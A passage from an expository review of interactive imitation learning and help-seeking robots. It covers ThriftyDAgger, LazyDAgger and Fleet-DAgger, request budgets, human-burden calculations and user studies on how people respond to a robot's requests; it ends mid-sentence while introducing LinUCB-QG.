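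### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

If the same threshold starts and ends an intervention, a robot near that threshold may repeatedly call the person and take back control as its performance varies slightly. SafeDAgger, an earlier method, has this problem because it gives the person control when it predicts that the robot's next action would differ from the person's by more than a set amount, and returns control to the robot otherwise. A household thermostat avoids rapid switching by using two thresholds, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off only at 21, which engineers call hysteresis.

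*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to SafeDAgger. The robot asks for help under the same rule, but the person keeps control until the gap between their actions and the robot's is well below the level that triggers a request. During an intervention, the program can measure this gap directly by comparing the person's actions with what it calculates the robot would have done. During training, the program also adds small random disturbances to the person's actions, so that the training data include corrections from a wider range of positions.

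On three simulated locomotion tasks with trained programs as supervisors, LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger, and the robots performed at least as well. In a later test, a real robot with a human supervisor had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger's rule led to 21 context switches and eight successes, and SafeDAgger's to 53 and two. The person performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger. The robot was no longer learning in either case, and both methods used the same rule for requesting help, so the difference came from when the interventions ended. SafeDAgger often took control back before the person had got the cloth through a difficult stage.

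ThriftyDAgger also uses separate thresholds for requesting help and returning control. The person keeps control until the risk score falls below the median of past scores and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's. With a 1% budget, the robot therefore asks for help in roughly its riskiest 1% of situations and gets control back only in the safer half.

Software agents can have the same problem. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how likely an agent was to complete a simulated household task, and called in a stronger helper whenever the estimate fell too low. The helper briefly improved the situation, but the estimate soon fell again after the original agent took over. In one run shown in the paper, this repeated switching did worse than calling the helper at random.

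### Results with a 1% budget

In the peg-insertion task, a simulated arm has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps while a person helped through a keyboard. HG-DAgger, one of the comparison methods, has no help requests; the person watches the robot the whole time and decides when to step in.

| Method | Interventions per episode in training | Human actions per episode in training | Successes alone, after training | Successes with help, after training |
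|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The training figures cover only successful episodes. ThriftyDAgger's autonomous success rate fell to 49% when Hoque and colleagues removed either the novelty score or the risk score, so both seem to matter.

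But ThriftyDAgger also received much more teaching. Its budget limited how often the robot could ask for help but not how long the person then had to help, and during training the person performed about 4,150 actions for it, compared with about 1,540 for SafeDAgger and 1,000 for LazyDAgger. This extra data may partly explain its higher success rate.

In the cable-routing task, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. After training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10 of 15. A robot trained only on demonstrations never succeeded. With human help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15 attempts, with an average of 0.4 interventions each.

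The person had nothing else to do in either of these tests. Hoque and colleagues therefore asked ten people to supervise three simulated peg-insertion robots while playing a card-matching memory game. When a chime sounded, the participant left the game, helped the waiting robots in the order their requests arrived, then went back to it. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and could not play.

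| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time spent controlling robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 seconds |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 seconds |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 533 seconds |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 seconds |

With ThriftyDAgger, robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs in the game than with LazyDAgger. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration on the NASA-TLX with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. Despite a 1% limit on requests, they still spent 58% of their time on the robots in the ThriftyDAgger sessions, which lasted about 626 seconds, because each request led to a long intervention.

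These results don't show how success changes with the budget. Hoque and colleagues used a 1% budget throughout and left other values to future work. SafeDAgger ran at a setting recommended in earlier research, and this setting marked about 20% of situations as unsafe. A setting that marked fewer situations as unsafe would have reduced its interventions, but might also have led to fewer successes.

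### When longer interventions cost less

For peg insertion, the published count of human actions is a total for the episode, equal to $C \times I$, so the burden is $C \times L$ plus that count. In training, the burden is $3.89L + 19.8$ for SafeDAgger and $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger.

| Switching time $L$, in steps | Burden with SafeDAgger | Burden with ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 43.6 |
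| 5 | 39.3 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 52.4 |
| 20 | 97.6 | 61.2 |

The two are equal when $L$ is about 7.9 steps, or around 16 seconds of switching per intervention, since an action took about two seconds in the study with the memory game. SafeDAgger's many short interventions would take less time for someone already sitting at the controls, while ThriftyDAgger's would take less time for someone who has to stop what they are doing and walk over to the robot.

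After training, the advantage of fewer interventions is clearer. SafeDAgger's burden is then $4.00L + 19.5$ and ThriftyDAgger's is $1.35L + 21.3$, so ThriftyDAgger's is lower whenever $L$ exceeds about 0.7 steps.

Dividing all the help given in each method's 20 attempts by the number of completed tasks gives a fairer comparison than counting only successful attempts, because the person also spends time on failures. By this measure, each completed task takes $2.73L + 26.4$ with LazyDAgger, $4.76L + 23.3$ with SafeDAgger and $1.35L + 21.3$ with ThriftyDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger has the lowest burden at any switching time. LazyDAgger's figure of $1.73L + 12.6$ covers only its 11 successes and leaves out its nine failures, which makes it look less burdensome than ThriftyDAgger until $L$ reaches about 23 steps. Twenty attempts per method is a small sample, but the calculation shows why a designer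 should not judge burden from successful episodes alone.

### Agents with a fixed number of requests

ThriftyDAgger's budget is a target rate, and the robot can exceed it. An agent with a hard cap can make only a set number of requests, so the user controls the tradeoff between success and help by choosing that number. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, gave such a cap to a simulated agent that had to find objects, such as a towel in the kitchen, in photographed buildings. When the agent asked for help, a program that knew the shortest route described the next few moves in words.

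The cap on requests is the number of steps allowed for the task, multiplied by the share of those steps that the agent may spend following advice, and divided by the number of steps each answer covers. For example, if the agent may spend 40% of a 40-step task following advice and each answer covers four steps, the cap is four requests.

The timing of the requests made a large difference. In buildings that the agent had not seen in training, it succeeded in 6.4% of tasks without help. When it could ask for help, with the same cap on requests each time, it succeeded in 20.0% of tasks if it used all its requests at the start, 25.1% if it asked at random times and 34.5% if it had learned when to ask.

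The agent learned when to ask for help from a rule that triggered a request if the agent had strayed from the route, seemed confused or was standing still. The rule also triggered a request once the number of requests left was at least the number of steps left. Using up the remaining requests makes sense if the score ignores unused ones, but a person would rather not spend the time answering them. A designer who caps requests should therefore also give the robot a reason not to use them all.

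Min and colleagues limit the number of requests in advance by penalizing the agent for each one. They calculate how many requests the best policy would make under a given penalty, then adjust the penalty until the expected number matches the budget. The calculation takes minutes and reuses data collected once, so a designer can try several budgets quickly. With about one intervention per task, their agent performed comparably to one that used help at every step, about eight times per task. Because the helpers were stronger language models or a search procedure, the experiment tested how well the agent chose when to request help, but not how a person would have coped with the requests.

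Other systems only discourage asking. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) penalizes a navigation agent during training for each request, and the penalty grows with the share of actions that the simulated human has already taken. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an exploration robot that loses reward for alerts that prove unnecessary and takes into account the time since its last alert. Either system may learn to ask rarely, but neither has a cap that would stop it from asking ten times in a difficult hour.

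### Dividing a few people among many robots

When several robots share a few supervisors, the number of people on duty limits how much help the robots can get at any moment. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study how to divide that help, and propose "return on human effort" as a measure:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward}}{1+\text{total human time}}\right].$$

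Here $M$ is the number of people and $N$ the number of robots. In the experiments, a robot earned a reward of one for each completed task. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

A high ratio doesn't always mean the best result. A fleet that completes 100 tasks with 10 hours of help has a higher ratio than an equally large fleet that completes 150 with 20 hours. If 20 hours are available anyway, the owner may prefer the second fleet. The ratio is most useful for comparing methods that use the same amount of human time.

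Hoque and colleagues tested a rule that sends people first to stuck robots, then to the most uncertain ones, and then to those at high risk of getting stuck. Early in training, the rule instead leaves stuck robots idle so that people can teach the others, because a robot that still performs badly would soon get stuck again. Each person also stays with a robot for a minimum time, which limits switching.

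With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, this rule completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three test environments, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. With four real arms pushing blocks and two human supervisors, the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer guide when people give the corrections, because a person may choose any of several equally good actions, and the robot then learns to be unsure which to take.

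The simulated supervisors were programs, and the model assumes that people can switch between robots instantly. This assumption sets $L$ to zero, which removes the burden that LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger were designed to reduce. The 8.8 figure is therefore weak evidence of how much time the same rule would save a person who has to work out what each new robot is doing.

### Where the number comes from

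None of these methods tells the designer how large the budget should be. One way to set it is to turn the burden formula around. If a person is willing to give the robot $B$ minutes a day and each request takes $L + I$ minutes, the robot can make

$$C = \frac{B}{L+I}$$

requests a day. Suppose someone will spare ten minutes, and a question takes 15 seconds to answer and another 45 seconds of switching. The robot can then ask ten questions a day. If it makes 500 decisions a day, the budget is a step-wise help rate of 2%. Counting only the 15 seconds of answering would have suggested 40 questions, and the person would have lost 40 minutes.

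For a fleet, the designer can use two quantities from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can look after:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}.$$

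A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of 10. If switching between robots takes another minute, the interaction time becomes two minutes and the fan-out falls to 5.5. Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that only one robot needs help at a time. In practice, several will need help at once, and some will have to wait.

The memory-game study allows a rough estimate of how many robots one person can help. With ThriftyDAgger, each of the three robots took about 122 seconds of the participant's time in a 626-second session. At that rate, five robots would take up all of one person's time, even if their requests never overlapped, leaving none for the card game.

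The budget can also change over time. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer people are available, and a higher one during training than after it. If the robot can't reach an acceptable success rate in the time people can give, the designer should treat this as a fault in the robot rather than raise the budget, because a higher budget doesn't give people more time.

### When the budget is spent

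The main objection to a cap is that the robot may use up its requests on harmless questions and have none left when something dangerous happens. In a mild example, the navigation agent used its last permitted request partway through a search for a towel and had to continue alone. It reached the towel, but a kitchen robot that had used its last question on cups might put the metal bowl in the microwave.

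A robot whose cap equals its average need will often have questions it can't ask. If questions arise independently at an average of ten a day, a cap of ten will be too low on about 42% of days. Raising the cap to 15 reduces this to about 5%, but the person must then be willing to answer up to 15 questions in a day.

The designer could reserve some questions for emergencies, for example three out of ten. On most days, though, the robot will then guess at some ordinary tasks while it still has unused questions. A more flexible approach is to let the robot decide whether each question is worth asking, given how many questions and how much time it has left. Nguyen's agent receives its remaining budget as an input, so it could learn to do this, though its training rewarded finding objects, not avoiding harm.

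Hazards could also be exempt from the cap, since few people would want a robot to keep quiet about a fire to save them a minute. But the robot has to recognise the hazard, and the scores in these systems are poorly suited to that. ThriftyDAgger's risk score estimates the chance that the task will fail, so it would treat a dropped ring and a burning microwave alike. An exemption can also be so broad that the cap has little effect. Most of KnowNo's prediction sets in Liang and colleagues' safety-critical tasks contained an unsafe option, so exempting all such sets would have lifted the cap for most of those tasks.

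A robot with no requests left can stop instead of guessing. Min and colleagues trained their agents to abandon a task when the estimated chance of success was too low. Stopping turns a possible silent error into an unfinished task, which is usually better, and it works even when nobody is available. However, the robot needs a safe way to stop. Hoque and colleagues assume in LazyDAgger that the robot can pause while it waits for a person. That is reasonable for a robot folding cloth, but one holding a pan of hot oil needs a fallback action, such as putting the pan down on a cold surface. The robot also has to notice the problem, and in the cloth-folding trials, both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have.

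A question can often wait until the person is free. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. While an agent waits, it can do other parts of its task or search for the answer itself. If it finds the answer, it can withdraw the question before the person sees it.

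The best order for answering questions can't always be worked out one task at a time. In one of their examples, task A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being resolved from existing records. Task B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If task C then joins the queue with a question that only the person can answer, it becomes better to answer B first, because A's answer will probably turn up in the records, leaving the person free for C. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

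A robot fleet would need to give danger much more weight than ordinary delay. The queue in the memory-game study served robots in order of arrival, so an urgent request could have waited behind two routine ones. Fleet-DAgger's rule does set priorities, but it ranks robots at risk of getting stuck below those that are already stuck and those that are merely uncertain. That order may suit a fleet learning to push blocks, but in a kitchen or on a road, a robot about to cause harm should be served first.

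## Experiments on how people react to being asked

A robot that stays within its question budget may still not get answers. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had a simulated robot ask people for help 1,260 times, and it got the help it needed 29% of the time. People ignored the robot 45% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21% of the time, and helped inaccurately or by mistake 4% of the time. If someone with a budget of ten questions a day behaved like these participants, the robot would get about three useful answers, and the other seven questions would still take some of that person's attention.

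Refusal is the easiest reaction to count, but people can also help and be annoyed, feel a heavier workload, or do their own work worse. Experiments that measured several of these reactions often found one without the others.

### Busyness and the frequency of asking

The 140 participants in this first study by Nanavati and colleagues each played an IT administrator in a two-dimensional online office with 31 rooms. They walked from room to room to maintain computers, and lost points if they started a task late. A mail robot, described to them as new to the building, sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Its deliveries were unrelated to the participants' work.

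Nanavati and colleagues varied how busy people were and how often the robot asked them for help. Busyness, $b$, is the shortest time in which the person could reach the next task, divided by the time available. Every participant experienced three levels of busyness: free time ($b = 0$), a medium level with just enough time to help the robot and still arrive on time ($b = 1/7$), and a high level with barely enough time for the person's own task ($b = 1/3$). The frequency of asking, $\rho$, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. Each participant experienced only one frequency, which ranged across participants from one encounter in five to every encounter.

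People helped much less when they were busy. Frequency had no significant effect on its own, but it had one in combination with busyness: the busier people were, the more a high frequency reduced their willingness to help. The fitted model gives the probability of help as

$$P(\text{help}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = h - 0.05 - 5.90\,b - 8.60\,b\,\rho,$$

where $h$ is the person's own helpfulness, which the robot can't observe directly and which is zero for an average person.

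For an average person with free time, $f = -0.05$ and the chance of help is 49%. At medium busyness, if the robot asks at one encounter in five, $f = -0.05 - 0.84 - 0.25 = -1.14$ and the chance falls to 24%. If it asks at every encounter, $f = -2.12$ and the chance is 11%. Multiplying each chance by the number of requests gives the help the robot can expect from an average person over 20 encounters.

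| Busyness | Chance of help, asking at 1 encounter in 5 | Chance of help, asking at every encounter | Times helped, 4 requests | Times helped, 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% | 1.95 | 9.75 |
| Medium | 24% | 11% | 0.97 | 2.14 |
| High | 7% | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At medium busyness, five times as many requests bring only about twice as much help. At high busyness, the same increase reduces the total help, so a robot that kept asking would annoy the person and get less done.

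People probably refused for different reasons at high and medium busyness. At high busyness, helping usually meant being late and losing points, so even someone who had never met the robot had good reason to refuse. At medium busyness, a person could help and still be on time, so the fall from 24% to 11% there is better evidence that repeated asking puts people off.

The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact numbers. The free-time row is flat because Nanavati and colleagues kept only the factors that significantly improved the model, which left frequency in it only as a multiplier of busyness. The raw data also didn't decline smoothly, with irregularities at frequencies of 0.4 and 0.8 that a model of this form can't reproduce.

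### Differences between people

The helpfulness term $h$ has a variance of 5.89, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. That standard deviation is larger than the difference in $f$ between free time and medium busyness with a request at every encounter. The next table applies the model to people one standard deviation below and above average helpfulness.

| Situation | Less helpful person | Average person | More helpful person |
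|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Medium busyness, asked at 1 encounter in 5 | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Medium busyness, asked at every encounter | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| High busyness, asked at 1 encounter in 5 | under 1% | 7% | 46% |
| High busyness, asked at every encounter | under 1% | under 1% | 8% |

A helpful person under moderate time pressure who is asked at every encounter is still more likely to help than an average person sitting in the lounge. A designer who plans for the average person will therefore be wrong about most of the people the robot meets. The average help rate is also higher than the average person's rate, because very helpful people raise it. Averaged over the whole range of $h$, the model predicts that about 35% of people would help at medium busyness when asked at one encounter in five, and about 24% when asked at every encounter. The corresponding rates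 for an average person ($h = 0$) are 24% and 11%.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons for the spread. Some thought the robot should ask the employees responsible for it, or should already know the layout. Others helped because they thought it would learn from them, or because they felt sorry for it as a newcomer. The robot didn't get better at finding rooms, and Nanavati and colleagues note that some people's help depended on seeing it improve.

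Busyness and frequency are of little use for predicting a person's response unless the model also includes that person's past responses. On data not used for fitting, a model that always predicted "won't help" was right 69% of the time. A model using busyness and frequency was right 70% of the time, one using only past responses was right 71% of the time, and one using all three was right 78% of the time.

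### A robot that learns whom to ask

In a second study, Nanavati and colleagues built the full model into a planner and tested it on another 100 people in the same virtual office. The robot earned one point for each correct room and lost 0.2 points for each request. Without help it had to pick one of the 31 rooms at random. If the robot considered only the present encounter, it should ask whenever the chance of help was above about 21%. By that rule, it should ask an average person at medium busyness if it has asked them at one encounter in five, because the chance of help is 24%, but not if it has asked them every time, because the chance is then 11%.

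The planner also looks ahead, and it updates its estimate of each person's helpfulness after every response. Suppose there were only the less helpful and the more helpful person from the table, and the robot thought each equally likely. If the person refuses in free time, the chance that they are the helpful one falls from 50% to about 8%. If they refuse when highly busy and asked at every encounter, it falls only to 48%, because nearly everyone refuses then. A robot that ignored busyness would mistake busy people for unhelpful ones. (The actual planner updates more slowly than this, because it allows for behaviour that the model can't explain.)

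Half the participants compared the full planner with one that used busyness and frequency but treated everyone alike. The other half compared it with one that learned about the person but ignored busyness and frequency. The robot met each participant 20 times under each planner.

| Average per participant | Full planner | Busyness and frequency only | Person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
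| Correct rooms | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Requests that brought help | 3.83 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| Requests refused or ignored | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |

The full planner earned about 1.5 times the reward of either simpler planner. The differences in correct rooms were not significant, so the firmest result is that people turned down a smaller share of the full planner's requests, about half compared with two-thirds for the other two.

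The size of the advantage in reward depends on the penalty of 0.2 per request. Nanavati and colleagues chose this value after trying several on simulated users, not by measuring how much a request burdens a person. The planners always asked when the penalty was zero and never asked when it was one, while at 0.2 they asked often enough for participants to form an impression of each robot. A designer can reuse the model of who helps, but would need another source for the penalty.

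Participants reported less discomfort with the full planner than with the one that treated everyone alike, mainly because they found the latter more "awkward". One wrote that the full planner's robot "stayed away after telling it no". However, the full planner did not differ significantly from either alternative on the NASA-TLX workload scale. The first study had also found little effect on workload. Mental demand was higher for people asked at two in five encounters than for those asked at one in five, but it didn't keep rising at higher frequencies. People seem to have noticed the extra questions without feeling that they had more to do, perhaps because ignoring a request in this game took almost no effort.

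A robot that learns whom to ask also raises a fairness problem, because it takes more time from the people who are most willing to help. Nanavati and colleagues cite research suggesting that women tend to be more helpful, or are expected to be, and warn that such a robot could burden women disproportionately. Reducing the total number of requests doesn't prevent this. Nanavati and colleagues suggest penalizing the robot for asking the same person repeatedly, which would reduce the gain from personalization.

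### Effects on the person's own work

A question might also make people worse at what they were doing. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*. Thirty students each memorized ten words, walked to one of four stations, and wrote the words down there with a pen that a robot brought. As they walked, the robot asked where they were going. Over 15 trials, the researchers varied the question's timing, its wording, and the distance between robot and person.

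The students remembered about 7.5 out of ten words whether or not the robot asked them a question. Mannem and colleagues made 27 comparisons with the control trial and found one significant difference, a small drop in precision when the robot asked from five metres away. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two such differences would be expected by chance.

Yet the students rated the robot as less helpful in every condition where it asked something. The differences were often less than one point on a five-point scale, for an exchange of about five seconds. The control trial always came first, so some of the drop could reflect boredom or tiredness. The paper also leaves unclear whether the robot took part in that trial, describing it both as having no questions and as taking place before the robot joined. The finding that memory did not decline is therefore more secure than the finding that questions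 made the robot seem less helpful.

In *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023), 39 people monitored remote robots while faults or unrelated messages interrupted them. Their task performance again didn't change significantly.

These results differ from older experiments with computer screens, where badly timed interruptions made people perform noticeably worse. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) cites an explanation from human-factors research that a message on a screen can cover the work, while a robot standing next to a table doesn't. Someone doing a physical task can keep the work in view and reach a convenient point before turning to the robot. Interruptions should therefore disrupt someone assembling furniture less than someone writing an email on the same screen where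 the robot's question appears.

### Waiting for a better moment

Banerjee and colleagues had 42 people build wooden structures from instructions, with two breaks of about six minutes. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own build. It first stopped at an observation point, then chose when to approach in a way that differed across three groups. For one group, it waited a random time. For another, a computer model estimated from the robot's camera whether the person seemed free, using cues such as posture, gaze and nearby objects. For the third, a hidden human judged this from the same video.

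| | Random timing | Timed by the computer model | Timed by a hidden human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that interrupted a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before approaching, when the person was building | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Requests ignored per session (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay before the person began to help (median) | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Rating for timing and consideration, out of 10 (median) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

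The delay in the table covers only visits that began while the person was building. Participants in all three groups finished about the same number of tasks, counting both their own builds and the robot's. They ignored fewer requests and responded faster when the human chose when the robot asked. The computer model's improvement over random timing was not significant on either measure, but people still rated that robot as more considerate. People can apparently appreciate a robot's attempt to pick a good moment even when its timing is not good enough to get it more help.

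The table also shows that the human-timed robot could take longer to get help. If a participant was building when it arrived, it needed roughly three minutes to start getting help, compared with about one minute for the robot that asked at random. Banerjee and colleagues don't count the time at the observation point as wasted, because the robot could look for someone else to ask in the meantime, but a home robot may have nobody else. The delay is harmless if the robot is asking where to put the cups, but not if the soup is boiling over.

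Good timing also moved the robot's requests into people's breaks. Participants in the human-timed group had about two minutes less idle time than those in the random group. Banerjee and colleagues count this as an improvement because they treat idle time as lost productivity. Someone interrupted while reading on the couch might disagree, although the ratings suggest that participants preferred losing part of a break to being interrupted during a build.

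Mannem and colleagues found no significant effect of timing, but their test was narrower. The robot asked either at the start of the walk or in the middle, and the person was holding ten words in memory at both points, so neither was a real break. The early questions also all came from 1.2 metres away, whereas most of the later ones came from farther off. The two experiments are compatible if the effect of timing depends on whether the person is occupied rather than how far along they are.

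Students found the robot more distracting than in the control trial only when it asked from five metres away. Mannem and colleagues conclude that a robot might do better to ask while it is close, even if the question could turn out to be unnecessary, than to risk having to ask later from across the room. This would make each question less irritating but raise the help rate, and they did not measure whether the trade is worthwhile.

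### What the robot asks

The wording also mattered. Students in the same study found "What station are you going to?" more distracting than no question, but they did not find yes-or-no questions more distracting. The open question required them to describe their destination while remembering the word list. However, it always gives the robot the information it needs, whereas if the robot guesses wrong in a yes-or-no question, it has to ask more. A planner with a short prediction set has an advantage here because it can name the two bowls it is deciding between.

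In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish three kinds of question a robot can ask a teacher while learning a task. In a label query, the robot asks whether something it did was correct. In a demonstration query, it asks to see the task performed, and in a feature query, it asks whether some detail is important. Each counts as one help request, but a demonstration may take the teacher a minute, while answering yes takes a second.

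People also need to understand what the robot is asking for. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, had some participants write help requests on a robot's behalf and others act on them in a browser game. Some helpers saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, and others did not. For 321 requests that went to both kinds of helper, those with the reference information succeeded 76.9% of the time and those without it 60.1%.

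The gap was widest when the helper had to connect two robot parts. Requests that only named the parts worked for 88.9% of informed helpers and 7.3% of uninformed ones. Requests that also described how the parts looked, such as their colour or shape, worked for 93.6% and 57.9%. The writers chose their own wording, so other differences between the requests may account for part of this change. Requests written by three language models left a similar gap, with success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%.

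The information that came with requests was clearly associated with workload, unlike the number of requests in Nanavati and colleagues' office. Uninformed helpers averaged 47.4 on the NASA-TLX and informed ones 37.7. In both groups, people who found a request clearer also reported less load. A robot could therefore stay within its budget and still be tiring to help if people have to work out what each question means, such as what a "Torvin" is.

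### Helping and being annoyed

People sometimes dislike being asked for help even when they always give it. In *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016), 19 pairs of people built Lego models at separate desks while a robot carried bricks and instructions between them. During a 20-minute phase, the robot pretended to get lost or stuck on every second trip and asked someone to push it. The pairs received 112 requests, about six per pair, and helped every time.

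This makes people look more willing than they may have been. One pair ignored several requests until the experimenter came in and told them to follow the robot's instructions. Everyone also needed the robot to finish the model, whereas participants lost nothing by turning down the mail robot. In 90% of cases, the person who had given the robot its last command was among those who helped. Bajones and colleagues suggest that this person felt responsible for the robot.

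Participants' ratings of the robot's intelligence and likability didn't fall significantly during the phase with faults. At first, helping the robot made the repetitive building task more engaging. But Bajones and colleagues saw that the frequent requests soon became annoying, especially when the robot got stuck on its last trip. Neither the number of times people successfully helped nor the questionnaires would have shown this annoyance. A field test that tracks only refusals could also miss it, at least while people still depend on the robot.

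*Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz) describes a pilot study in which a robot called Simon used gestures to ask about what it was being taught. The questions showed promise for making the teaching more accurate and efficient, but they seemed to upset the balance of the interaction for the teacher. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) then compared a robot that asked at every turn, one that asked only under certain conditions, and one that waited until the teacher invited a question. People liked a learner that asked questions, but they wanted to stay in control, and constant questions made the interaction undesirable.

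Letting the person decide when to take questions would suit a robot learning to sort toys. It wouldn't help much with the metal bowl, because the person doesn't know the robot is about to make a mistake and so has no reason to invite a question.

### When asking makes a robot more likable

There is also evidence that asking can improve how people see a robot. In *Can You Help Me?*, Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 100 children aged six to ten play a treasure-hunting game alongside a small robot. Four times, the robot said that its camera had disconnected or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then asked half the children for help and told the other half that it would guess. In each half, the robot described its problem either neutrally or with emotion, for example by saying that it was scared.

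Children trusted the robot more if it asked for help (an average of 2.72 on a scale from 0 to 3) than if it guessed (2.43). This held for both the neutral and the emotional robot. They felt closer to the emotional robot if it asked (2.56) than if it didn't (2.06), and were keener to play with it again. Asking made no significant difference to how close they felt to the neutral robot. It also didn't significantly affect how much social support children felt from the robot, or whether they fetched its charger at the end.

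The comparison is useful because both robots admitted to being unsure. A designer who lowers a robot's help rate may have it guess instead of asking, and these children had slightly less trust in a robot that openly guessed than in one that asked for help. Flanagan and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that children trust people who admit uncertainty more than people who confidently give wrong answers.

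These results are consistent with the fall in helping that Nanavati and colleagues measured. The children took turns with the robot and had nothing else to do when it asked. Their situation was most like that of the participants with free time, whose willingness to help also didn't depend significantly on frequency. Four requests in about 15 minutes from a robot the children had just met are also weak evidence of how people would respond to the hundredth request from a robot in their home. Adults may respond less warmly, since even within this group, older children felt less close to the robot than younger ones.

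### How long the experiments lasted

People took part in only a single session in each of these experiments. Nanavati and colleagues' two studies took 35 and 50 minutes, and Banerjee and colleagues' took about 50. The experiments therefore can't show whether someone who helps on Monday will still be helping a month later. When people say that a robot's questions wear them out, they usually mean that they become less willing to help over such longer periods.

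In the highest frequency group, the robot asked each participant for help 20 times in about half an hour, which is far more than most people would put up with at home. But many requests in one afternoon differ from a few every day, because the participant gets paid and never sees the robot again afterwards.

The fitted model can't fill this gap. Its frequency term covers only the last five encounters, so it makes the same prediction for someone the robot has asked at every encounter for a year as for someone it has asked five times in a row. The helpfulness term is fixed for each person. The planner would gradually revise its estimate if someone became less willing, but the model doesn't include repeated asking as a cause of that change.

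People's responses to a robot's requests could improve or worsen over time. Bajones and colleagues saw the appeal of helping wear off within minutes, and the novelty of a new robot would probably wear off too. But people may also get quicker at answering, or become attached to a robot they have often helped. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same robot for several weeks, vary how often it asks, and compare responses to early and late requests made when people are equally busy. Otherwise, a designer could easily conclude that people had lost patience when they were just busier that month.

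## Trials of robots that learn when a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to help the task more than the interruption burdens the person. To apply this rule, a robot has to estimate both the benefit and the burden. Nanavati and colleagues' mail robot estimated whether a person would help, but its designers chose the penalty for each request themselves. Other teams have built robots that estimate the benefit of an answer, the burden of a question or both, and have tested them with people.

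### Predicting the workload of a question

A robot arm with a fork could feed some of the people who can't feed themselves, but banana slices and raw carrots need different ways of skewering, and nobody can train the arm on every food in advance. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, let the robot ask the person it is feeding. (This is a different Banerjee from the one who studied robots interrupting people at building tasks.)

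They treat each attempt as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks one action and finds out only how well that action worked. Here the situation is a camera image of a piece of food. The robot can choose one of six ways to skewer the food, or ask a person, who names the best of the six for the robot to carry out.

The method builds on LinUCB, an existing algorithm that never asks. For each skewering action $a$, LinUCB estimates the chance of success, $\theta_a^T x$, from the image features $x$. It adds a bonus, $\alpha b_a$, which is large when the robot has little experience of that action on similar food, and picks the action with the highest total. The new version, LinUCB-QG (for "query gap"), compares the most promising action $a^*$ with the runner-up $a^-$:

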